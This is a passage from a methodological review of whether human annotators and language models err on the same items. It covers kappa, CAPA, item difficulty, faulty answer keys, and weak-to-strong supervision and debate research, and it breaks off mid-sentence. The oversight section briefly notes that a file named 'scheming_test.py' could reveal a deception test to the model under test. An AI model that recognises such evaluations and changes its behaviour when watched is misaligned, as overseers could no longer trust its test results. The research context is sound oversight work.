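# Do Language Models and Human Annotators Make Mistakes on the Same Items?

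## Why compare the mistakes of human and model labelers

Labeling, or annotation, means assigning an answer to each item in a collection, such as a category for a sentence, a choice from a list for an exam question, or a diagnosis for a patient case. Social scientists label texts to count what is in them, and machine-learning developers need labels to train and test their systems. People did this work for a long time, but large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now do much of it too, often from the same written instructions. Both make mistakes, and it isn't obvious whether they make them on the same items.

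### Labelers and reference labels

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from crowdworkers, students, an expert and a language model. The task was to read sentences from German restaurant reviews and mark which aspect each one judged (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether the judgment was favorable. The crowdworkers were 30 German speakers from Prolific, an online service that recruits paid study participants. They earned £9 an hour and labeled 200 sentences each, after reading guidelines and watching a short video. Students also labeled the sentences, with three students per sentence and the majority deciding. The expert, a doctoral student with experience of such data, checked and corrected an earlier set of labels. The model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, received a prompt (written instructions)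 with 30 worked examples and labeled every sentence five times so that the researchers could take a majority vote.

To call any of these labels a mistake, researchers need a reference label, also called a "gold label" or "ground truth", to score the others against. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), reference labels ideally come from domain experts or objective criteria. Donhauser and colleagues had two experienced annotators separately label 924 sentences in five batches. After each batch, the annotators discussed their disagreements and tightened the guidelines.

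Other studies take their reference labels from crowdworkers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, uses the majority vote of three or six crowdworkers as the reference label for each of 1,200 items. A domain expert then relabeled 120 of those items without seeing the votes. The expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (0.65 against 0.47, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is some evidence that the crowdworkers' labels varied around a view the expert shared, though 120 items is a small sample.

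Reference labels can still be wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out three possible explanations for a mismatch between a model's label and a human one: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and instructions allow more than one defensible answer. Models may also help to make the reference set. The *Methodological Guide* lists the option of having a model draft the labels and people verify them. Any mistake the checkers miss then becomes a reference label, and a later model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

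### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Accuracy is the share of items a labeler gets right, but it doesn't show which items those are. Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 items and each get 80 right. Each item falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the person is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. With these accuracies, the number of items both get wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

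| Items out of 100 | All errors shared | Errors unrelated | No errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the human wrong | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the model wrong | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom row is the shared error rate, the share of all items that both labelers get wrong. Here it can range from 0% to 20%. If the errors are independent, the model will be wrong on about a fifth of the 20 items the person got wrong, or about 4 items. Error consistency, also known as kappa, corrects for this chance overlap.

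The difference matters to anyone who uses one labeler to check the other. If the person and the model have complementary errors, meaning they share none, every mistake causes a disagreement, and a reviewer can find them all by checking only the 40 disputed items. If they share all their errors and there are only two possible labels, they agree on all 100 items, so the reviewer has no disagreements to check. Reporting only the two accuracies would not distinguish these cases.

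### Small models in the place of people

The same issue runs through a line of research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favors the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when they can't, for instance when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code. The team, at OpenAI, studied the problem by analogy. A small model plays the human supervisor, and a larger model plays the system that surpasses people. For a given task the procedure has three steps:

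1. Train the small model on reference labels, then have it label new items. This model is the weak supervisor, and its labels contain its mistakes.
2. Train the larger model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on reference labels. Its accuracy serves as the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy)

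If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's performance. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested image classifiers on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption that the supervisor had not seen in training, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them.

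Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. A student can therefore outperform a flawed supervisor, but by how much depends heavily on the task.

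Some recovery scores use a different starting point from PGR. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures progress from the student's accuracy before any training. In one of its baseline runs, a student with 13 billion parameters went from 73.8% to 74.7% after training on a small model's labels, compared with 81.2% after training on reference labels. The paper scores this run at 12%. PGR measures from the small model's own accuracy, 43.1%, and would give the same run 83%.

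Burns and colleagues give practical reasons for using a small model in place of human labelers. The setup works with any pair of models and any task, and experiments run quickly because nobody has to recruit people. But it relies on an assumption, here called the stand-in assumption, that small models' mistakes resemble people's in the respects that matter. Small models and people can fail on different items, as long as a training method that copes with a small model's mistakes would also cope with a person's. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that today's weak models may make different types of errors from those of people supervising superhuman systems. As one check, they proposed having third-grade children supervise a strong model and seeing whether the results look similar.

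Work from 2025 and 2026 still assumes that a weak model can stand in for a human supervisor. Jeon and colleagues describe the weak model as simulating human supervision, and they train several weak models from different random starting points to represent "human annotators with diverse backgrounds". Their experiments don't test whether changing the random seed produces differences like those between people. Uzunoğlu and colleagues motivate their method with the breakdown of human supervision, but define "weak" and "strong" by model size.

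In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), "the weak model stands in for humans". The project's nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on the labels of a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. They reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, adds that when the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on a production-scale model, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. A method can evidently work well for one pair of models and do little for another, and a human supervisor differs more from a small model than one model does from another.

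The substitution also appears in research on debate, where two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Burns and colleagues to support using weak models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human and model judges can respond differently. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The people had more room to improve because they started much lower, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief. Even so, a researcher who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have wrongly concluded that debate doesn't help people.

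### Three separate questions

Human and model mistakes can resemble each other in three ways. They can occur on the same items, they can be the same wrong answers to those items, and they can have the same effect on a student.

When there are only two possible labels, a human and a model that both mislabel an item must give the same wrong answer. A four-option exam question has three wrong answers, and a physician and a model can both miss a diagnosis while naming different diseases. Matching errors are harder for a reviewer to notice, because the agreement looks like confirmation, while different answers signal a problem.

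It is harder to tell from the labels how errors will affect a student model. Two of the student annotators in the restaurant study misunderstood the guidelines and marked every aspect that a sentence did not mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. A model trained on those labels could learn this regular error, but the same number of scattered mistakes would give it no such pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues suspect that results depend on how easily the student can imitate its supervisor's errors. They think human errors might be easier to imitate because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas nobody had trained their student models to predict small models. It also matters which items are mislabeled. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes a failure in which the student becomes confidently wrong on items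 in the weak model's blind spots, and average accuracy can hide this. If people have different blind spots, an experiment with small models will test for this failure on the wrong items.

### Reasons to expect overlap, and reasons to expect difference

The simplest reason to expect overlap is that some items are hard for everyone. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students and 13 models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies on which the students agreed best, the models' average agreement with one student was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and about 0.66 where they disagreed. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement rose among the students and also between the students and most of the recent models, which suggests that the unclear instructions had confused both. The researchers deliberately used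 no reference labels, so these results are evidence about disagreement, which does not always mean that someone made a mistake.

Training is another reason to compare their mistakes, because language models learn from text that people wrote and developers then adjust them using people's judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that a model trained on systematically flawed human judgments will make systematic mistakes too, mostly of the kind that human reviewers fail to catch. The paper also expects "alien mistakes" that no person would make. In its example, a model writes a test for deceptive behavior in another model and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Both claims are arguments, and the paper doesn't estimate how common either kind of mistake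 is.

People get tired and distracted. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, a possible sign of inattention. Longer tweets produced hardly any more disagreement than short ones, so difficulty, as roughly measured by length, does not seem to explain the decline. Fatigue is only one possible explanation, since the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines and the students often labeled the same tweet days apart. If a person's mistake depends on when they reached an item, there is no reason to expect a model to fail on that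 item too.

One weakness of models is that they are sensitive to wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that a model's labels change between prompts that mean the same thing, especially on tasks that call for interpretation. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while substituting synonyms made no significant difference. Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can substantially shift people's answers too. Whether the same rewording would push a person and a model toward the same mistake is a separate question.

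## How the overlap of mistakes is measured

To measure overlap, researchers mark two labelers' answers to the same items as right or wrong and count the items both got wrong. They also need to compare that count with the number expected by chance, because two labelers can share some mistakes even if their mistakes are unrelated.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of items, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Their results therefore match on 82% of items by chance alone. For any two accuracies p₁ and p₂:

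expected match = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this formula to compare people with image-recognition networks. Their measure, error consistency, adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

kappa = (observed match − expected match) ÷ (1 − expected match)

Two labelers match on an item when both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 0 when they match as often as they would if their errors were unrelated, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. The person and model from earlier each got 80 of 100 items right. If they share all 20 errors, kappa is 1. If they share 4, it is 0, and if they share none, it is −0.25. Kappa can't go lower at those accuracies, because both labelers are right on at least 60 items.

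*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive interpretation of kappa. If two labelers are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result on some items and answers independently on the rest, kappa is the share of items copied.

This reading is unreliable when the labelers' accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high kappa can be. If one labeler is right on 95% of items and the other on 60%, kappa can't exceed about 0.15, even if the weaker labeler also gets wrong every item the better one gets wrong. If one labeler is perfect and the other isn't, kappa is always 0. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in their appendix that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". A low kappa between a weak labeler and a strong one may therefore reflect only the difference in their accuracies.

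### A clinical audit, worked through

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure overlap on their own cases before they adopt a language model as a second reader. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer, because seeing it first might lead them to adopt its mistakes. The model then gets the same information, and reviewers score both against a standard chosen in advance. In the paper's invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician is wrong in 9.5% overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, rather than 1.5%.

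| Cases out of 1,000 | Observed | Expected if errors were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 845 | 837 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 88 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |

The 15 shared errors are 2.1 times the number expected by chance. Kappa is still only about 0.10, because the results match in 86.0% of cases and chance alone would give 84.4%, an excess of 1.6 percentage points out of a possible 15.6.

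Both figures are correct. By chance, the clinician and the model would share only 7 errors, so the roughly 8 additional errors they share are enough to double the number. Kappa instead compares this excess with the largest excess possible. This pair is far from that maximum because in 140 of the 155 cases with at least one error, only one of the two was wrong.

The ratio to chance also depends heavily on how common errors are. If two labelers are wrong on exactly the same half of the items, their kappa is 1, but their rate of shared errors is only twice the rate expected by chance (50% against 25%). The ratio is slightly higher in the hospital example, where kappa is 0.10.

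Reporting only one of the figures would mislead. A hospital that saw only the kappa of 0.10 might treat the errors as nearly independent and expect both readers to misdiagnose 7 patients per 1,000, when the actual number will be 15. A hospital that saw only "2.1 times chance" might reject a model that was right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinician got wrong. The shared error rate of 1.5% should be reported with both figures because it is the proportion of patients whom neither reader diagnosed correctly.

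Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how the pieces fit together. They study how often two models both accept a false statement, a case of what earlier work called the double-fault rate. With error rates e₁ and e₂, and a correlation r between the errors:

shared error rate = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

The shared error rate is the overlap expected by chance plus the excess over chance. It can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the shared error rate is 0.5% if the errors are unrelated and can be at most 5%, so it can vary tenfold with no change in either accuracy.

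The formula also implies that a labeler whose errors are less correlated with a person's can still share more of them if it makes more errors overall, so choosing a less similar labeler may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. In one version of the test, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the shared error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, the correlation also fell, but the shared error rate rose slightly.

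The hospital's 15 shared errors are also a small number to base a decision on. Amoei and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% for the shared error rate. If the two overall error rates stay fixed, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.02 to 0.23. They suggest, as an example cutoff, rejecting a tool if its shared error rate is above 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass that test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits, so failing a small audit is weak evidence of overlap. When the confidence interval includes the cutoff, Amoei and colleagues consider the audit too small to decide, and the hospital must either review more cases or restrict how it uses the tool.

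Research studies have the same problem. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items per labeler. They also recommend accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%, because very accurate labelers make too few errors to compare. The clinician and the model in the example are both above 90%. A hospital can't make its cases harder to get a better estimate, so it needs more cases.

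### Which wrong answer, and how confidently

Kappa records only whether each labeler was right, so two different wrong answers to the same item count as a match. It also ignores confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models choosing between two answers, where one gives the first answer a probability of 49% and the other gives it 51%. The two models nearly agree, but a measure based on their final choices counts them as disagreeing.

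Goel and colleagues' alternative is CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which keeps the kappa formula but changes its inputs. For each item, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all items.

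For expected agreement, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and let k be the number of options. CAPA assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options:

expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) ÷ (k − 1)

The paper gives an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The correct answers are A and then B. One model gives option A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models therefore choose A twice and are right only on the first question, so their error consistency is a perfect 1.00. Their CAPA is only 0.21, because the second model was much less sure of its answers. The observed agreement used to calculate CAPA is 0.61, and the expected agreement is 0.505.

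People usually give one label and no probabilities, so CAPA can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen answer and 0 to the rest. With two options, it reduces to error consistency, but with more, it also depends on which wrong answer each labeler gave. Suppose a person and a model take a 100-question exam with four options per question, and both miss the same 20 questions. Error consistency is 1 whichever wrong answers they gave. CAPA is 1 if they always give the same wrong answer, about 0.62 if they pick among the wrong options at random, and about 0.42 if they never pick the same one.

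Assuming that every wrong option is equally tempting is a weakness, since exam writers often include a wrong answer designed to attract people who make a particular mistake. If 80% of those who miss a question choose one wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unrelated labelers who both miss it will give the same wrong answer 66% of the time. With equally tempting options, they would do so 33% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar baseline. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and compares this with the rate expected from random picks, which is 12.7% on one of its question sets. Some of the excess over that rate could come from tempting options, which would attract people too.

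CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to answers, and Goel and colleagues found that these were overconfident in models tuned to follow instructions. CAPA also works best with a fixed list of answers. For free text, someone first has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same.

### Hard items create overlap on their own

A person and a model can share more errors than the chance formula predicts, even if neither has influenced the other and they have learned nothing in common. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and each labeler gets 5% of the easy items and 35% of the hard ones wrong, with errors that are independent within each half. Each is wrong on 20% of items overall, so the chance formula predicts shared errors on 4%. They actually share errors on 0.25% of the easy items and 12.25% of the hard ones, an average of 6.25%, which gives a kappa of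 about 0.14.

That is higher than the kappa in the hospital example, so differences in difficulty could easily account for all the excess there. Amoei and colleagues point to a precedent in software engineering, where engineers had assumed that independently written versions of a program would fail independently. When researchers ran 27 versions through a million tests each, the versions failed together far more often than that assumption predicted. One explanation is that some inputs are harder for any program.

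Athreya and Malladi (2026) show in *More Accurate, Less Human* that, for one model and a group of people, kappa is a rescaled covariance between whether the model gets each item right and the share of people who do. It is positive when the model tends to fail on the items that people find hard. In the example above, if the items that are hard for people were the easy ones for the model, the shared error rate would be 1.75% and kappa would be −0.14. Difficulty therefore produces overlap only when the person and the model find some of the same items hard.

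This overlap is a distortion only for some questions. It isn't one for the hospital, because a misdiagnosis by both readers harms the patient equally whatever caused it. But a researcher who takes a positive kappa as evidence that the model learned human mistakes from its training data could be wrong.

One way to separate the two is to include difficulty in the chance baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) does this for language models using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, then uses both to predict how likely each answer is to be right. One of the paper's datasets covered 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Measured against baselines without difficulty, including one based on CAPA, the models showed strong excess agreement. When difficulty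 was added, most of the excess shrank substantially, and some of it became slightly negative.

Correcting for question difficulty can remove real overlap. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counts as hard because many models miss it. If the models share a weakness, the method counts it as difficulty and the overlap disappears. When they included only OpenAI's models, the estimated excess agreement among those models fell to the level of noise. It reappeared as they added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

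Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty did not explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Jo and colleagues' results make that conclusion harder to accept without further tests, but they don't show how much of the agreement is due to difficulty.

For comparisons with people, the difficulty estimates should come from people. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) defines difficulty by the error rates of a nationwide group of test-takers rather than by the models' own disagreements, because using those disagreements would make it impossible to test whether models fail where people fail. Ideally the estimates would come from people outside the comparison, so that one person's odd mistakes don't count as difficulty.

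### Wrong reference labels look like shared errors

If the answer key is wrong and two labelers both give the correct answer, the researcher records a shared error. In a set of 1,000 items, a key that is wrong on 2% of them can add 20 such errors. Two labelers who made no mistakes would each score only 98%, with a kappa of 1.

Errors in the answer key still have a large effect when the labelers do make mistakes. Suppose two labelers are each right on 90% of 1,000 items and their errors are unrelated, so they share 10 errors, the number expected by chance. If the key has the wrong answer for 20 of the items both got right, each labeler will be scored as making 120 errors, and 30 of these will be shared, compared with about 14 expected by chance. That is 2.1 times chance, the same ratio as in the hospital example, and kappa is about 0.15, even though all of the apparent excess comes from the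 key.

Errors in the answer key matter much less when researchers only want to rank models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how efficiently computer code runs, notes that a "wrong label is wrong for every model at once". Such errors lower all the scores together and rarely change which model ranks higher. In the benchmark's tests, few models swapped places even when about 15% of the labels were wrong. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for ranking models but unsuitable for measuring shared errors.

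A rate of 2% is realistic. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks using the answers of 114 models. On a correctly keyed item, stronger models should be right more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel flagged 874 of 19,164 items because stronger models were less likely to match the key. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. For example, one reference answer on business etiquette in Japan stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Some of the wrong keys came from automatic labeling rules, and others were copied from older benchmarks.

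When strong models share a mistake on an item with a correct key, the item looks the same as one with a wrong key. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' verdicts on which keys were wrong, and inspected flagged items by hand. In a study of errors shared by people and models, experts need to make the final decision about which keys are wrong, because otherwise the errors being studied could be deleted. The experts should also check some items that both labelers supposedly got right, in case the key contains a mistake that both labelers made.

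Wrong answer keys don't explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied models making rough numerical estimates and found that their errors were strongly correlated across questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was not the main source of the shared error.

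Some shared errors can also be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. In one of the paper's illustrations, two models share errors on 10 of 100 such pairs, and this check finds 6. It misses the other 4 because at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which is consistent but wrong. The result is therefore a minimum, and it can be far too low for models that rarely contradict themselves.

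### People compared with people

No fixed value of kappa counts as high. People also differ from one another in which items they get wrong, so the natural comparison for the kappa between a model and a person is the kappa between two people labeling the same items.

Geirhos and colleagues had ten people and a set of image-recognition networks identify objects in pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa between ResNet-50, a standard network, and a person was 0.068, compared with 0.331 between two people. Although 0.331 is far below a perfect score of 1, the people were still much more consistent with one another than with the network.

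But part of that gap comes from the cap on kappa. People correctly named the shape in about 78% of the pictures and ResNet-50 in 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.12, however similar the errors were. Klein and colleagues reanalyzed a larger set of experiments with 52 networks and confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than networks were with people. But the confidence intervals were too wide to separate most of the networks from each other.

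More recent models come closer to people on at least one task. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that the same ten people had identified. The average kappa between two people was 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four reached that kappa with people, and the other 30 had a median of 78% of it. A model's kappa of 0.40 is therefore fairly close to the average between two people, though it may look low on its own.

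The human figure is uncertain. In the silhouette study, kappa for pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a researcher who recruited only two people could have set a very low or a very high standard for the models. Averaging over a group can also make the comparison unfair, because the group's average is less noisy than any one person's answers. Athreya and Malladi checked this by comparing each person with the average of the other nine. The mean was 0.487, almost the same as for pairs, so averaging gave the models no advantage here.

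The order of the items can also affect the measured overlap. If everyone labels them in the same order and gets tired toward the end, people will share errors on the last items for reasons unrelated to their content. That would raise the measured overlap between people and make the models' errors look less human by comparison. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each person.

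The same comparison is useful when there are no reference labels and researchers can measure only agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* revisits 14 studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed poorly, their agreement with one another was only 0.28 on a chance-corrected scale, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Low scores alone therefore don't show that the models did worse than people. On the other seven tasks, people agreed with one another at 0.61, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64.

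## Studies in which people and models annotate the same texts

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from studies in which people and a model label the same texts and researchers score both against the same reference labels. Ideally, the researchers then report how many items both got right, only the people got right, only the model got right, and both got wrong. Some report only the two accuracies and the accuracy of a combined label. Those figures give a range for the number of shared errors, but the range is usually wide.

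### Gains from combining labels

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team collected the labels in 2023, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the study is still a good test of what a combined label can show. Labelers decided whether each of 3,177 sentence segments from the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers gave background, a purpose, a method, a finding or something else. A pathologist on the research team who had helped develop the categories provided the reference labels. A computer scientist on the team labeled the same segments and matched 85.9% of these labels, which gives a rough idea of how well a careful non-specialist can do.

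Each of the 415 workers used one of two interfaces, and 20 workers labeled each segment in each interface. A simple majority vote was right on only 44.2% of segments with the more advanced interface. He and colleagues then dropped workers who had failed quality checks and tried eight ways of combining the remaining labels, most of which estimate how reliable each worker is. The best of these was right on 81.5% of segments. GPT-4 labeled every segment five times, and its majority label was right on 83.6%.

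The best crowd method and GPT-4 did well on different categories. The table gives the share of segments that each labeled correctly, by category.

| Category | Crowd | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 77% | 91% |
| Purpose | 62% | 84% |
| Method | 85% | 87% |
| Finding | 85% | 78% |
| Other | 29% | 90% |

The researchers then added GPT-4 to the pool as one more worker. With the advanced interface, two of the eight methods now beat GPT-4 alone, at 87.5% and 87.0%. Most of the improvement came from the "findings" category, the only one where the crowd did better.

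GPT-4 alone mislabeled about 521 segments, and the best combination of its labels with the crowd's mislabeled about 397, so the crowd's labels must have corrected at least 124 of GPT-4's errors. If the combined label always matches either GPT-4's or the crowd's, which is roughly how these methods work, both can be wrong on at most 12.5% of segments, compared with 3.0% expected by chance. Kappa for whether they mislabel the same segments could be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.66. The improvement rules out near-total overlap, but the errors could still be unrelated or strongly related.

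A combination that fails to help is even weaker evidence. The other six methods combined the same advanced-interface crowd labels with the same GPT-4 labels and scored between 58% and 80%, below GPT-4 alone. With the basic interface, none of the eight methods beat GPT-4. So the crowd labels included useful corrections, but most methods failed to separate them from the crowd's errors. The 87.5% is also somewhat inflated, since it is the best of 16 results and the researchers needed the reference labels to identify it.

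Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a simpler rule on a task closer to supervising AI systems. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and asked whether each was factually accurate. A separate group of high-quality human raters supplied the reference labels. The model under test searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. The human annotators were 475 Prolific participants, who gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

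The model was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority of the participants on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues used the model's answer when its confidence was above 0.62 and the participants' majority answer otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. They used the participants' answers for only 280 sentences, of which the participants got 71.3% right and the model 60.5%.

These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the model was right about 92% of the time and the participants about 82%. On the 280 sentences where the model was unsure, its accuracy was 32 points lower and the participants' was 11 points lower, so people and the model apparently find some of the same sentences hard. Using the participants' verdicts on those 280 sentences added about 30 correct labels. As with GPT-4 and the crowd, the figures don't determine how many errors the two sides share. The number could be anywhere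 from 0 to about 205, compared with 46 expected by chance.

The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, which probably inflates the gain a little. But a range of other cutoffs also beat the model alone, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Another approach is to ask experts who was right whenever a model contradicts an existing label. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using the averaged predictions of several models, including GPT-4. They compared the models with crowdworkers on one collection, SummEval, which holds 1,600 machine-written summaries that both crowdworkers and experts had rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. They treated the experts' ratings as the reference and looked at cases where the models and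 the crowdworkers differed by more than one point. The more confident the models were, the more likely their ratings were to be closer to the experts' ratings than the crowdworkers' were.

They found the same pattern in four datasets from a collection called TRUE, where the task is to decide whether a text is consistent with a source, such as a summary with the original article. This time they compared the models with the labels that came with the datasets, not with labels from new crowdworkers. Where a model and the existing label disagreed, two of the researchers relabeled the item without seeing either label. When the models' confidence was above 95%, the existing label was wrong in more than two-thirds of these disagreements. It was wrong less often when their confidence was lower.

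These results are good evidence that people make mistakes on items a model gets right, and that a confident model can help find those mistakes. They don't show whether people and models also make the same mistakes. In TRUE, Nahum and colleagues accepted the existing label as correct whenever the models agreed with it, so any error shared by the label and the models would have gone undetected.

BEGIN, a dialogue dataset and one of the four, shows how much this matters. The models disagreed with 34.4% of the 160 labels tested, and the experts judged 21.2% of the labels to be wrong. Only the existing label was wrong on 34 items, only the models were wrong on 21, and both count as right on the remaining 105. Because every label the models agreed with counts as right, there can be no shared errors, and kappa is −0.19, which would suggest that people and models make mistakes on the same items less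 often than chance would predict. If 10 of the 105 agreed labels were wrong, kappa would be 0.05.

### Studies that count all four outcomes

Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to fill in all four groups. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*) collected 3,957 items from eight datasets about tasks that matter for overseeing AI. In one, the labeler decides whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, and in another, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse. Others involve facts, cultural knowledge or choosing the better of two replies. The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific. Unless stated otherwise, the human answer is the most common answer among three people working without help. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The reference labels came with the datasets, and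 the researchers used only datasets whose labels they considered at least 90% accurate.

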